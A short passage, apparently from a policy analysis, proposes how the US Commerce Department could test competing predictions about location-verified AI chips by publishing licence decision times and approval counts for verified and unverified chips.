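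Commerce could test the supporters' prediction by publishing how long it takes to decide on licences for verified and unverified chips going to the same country, and how many it approves. If verified chips were not getting faster decisions or more approvals after a year or two, the promise of new markets would look unfounded. If they were, and neoclouds did not cancel, the industry's warning would look wrong, at least for location checks that a company imposes by contract. DQIndia objects specifically to a government mandate, so its objection could be tested only after a law took effect.
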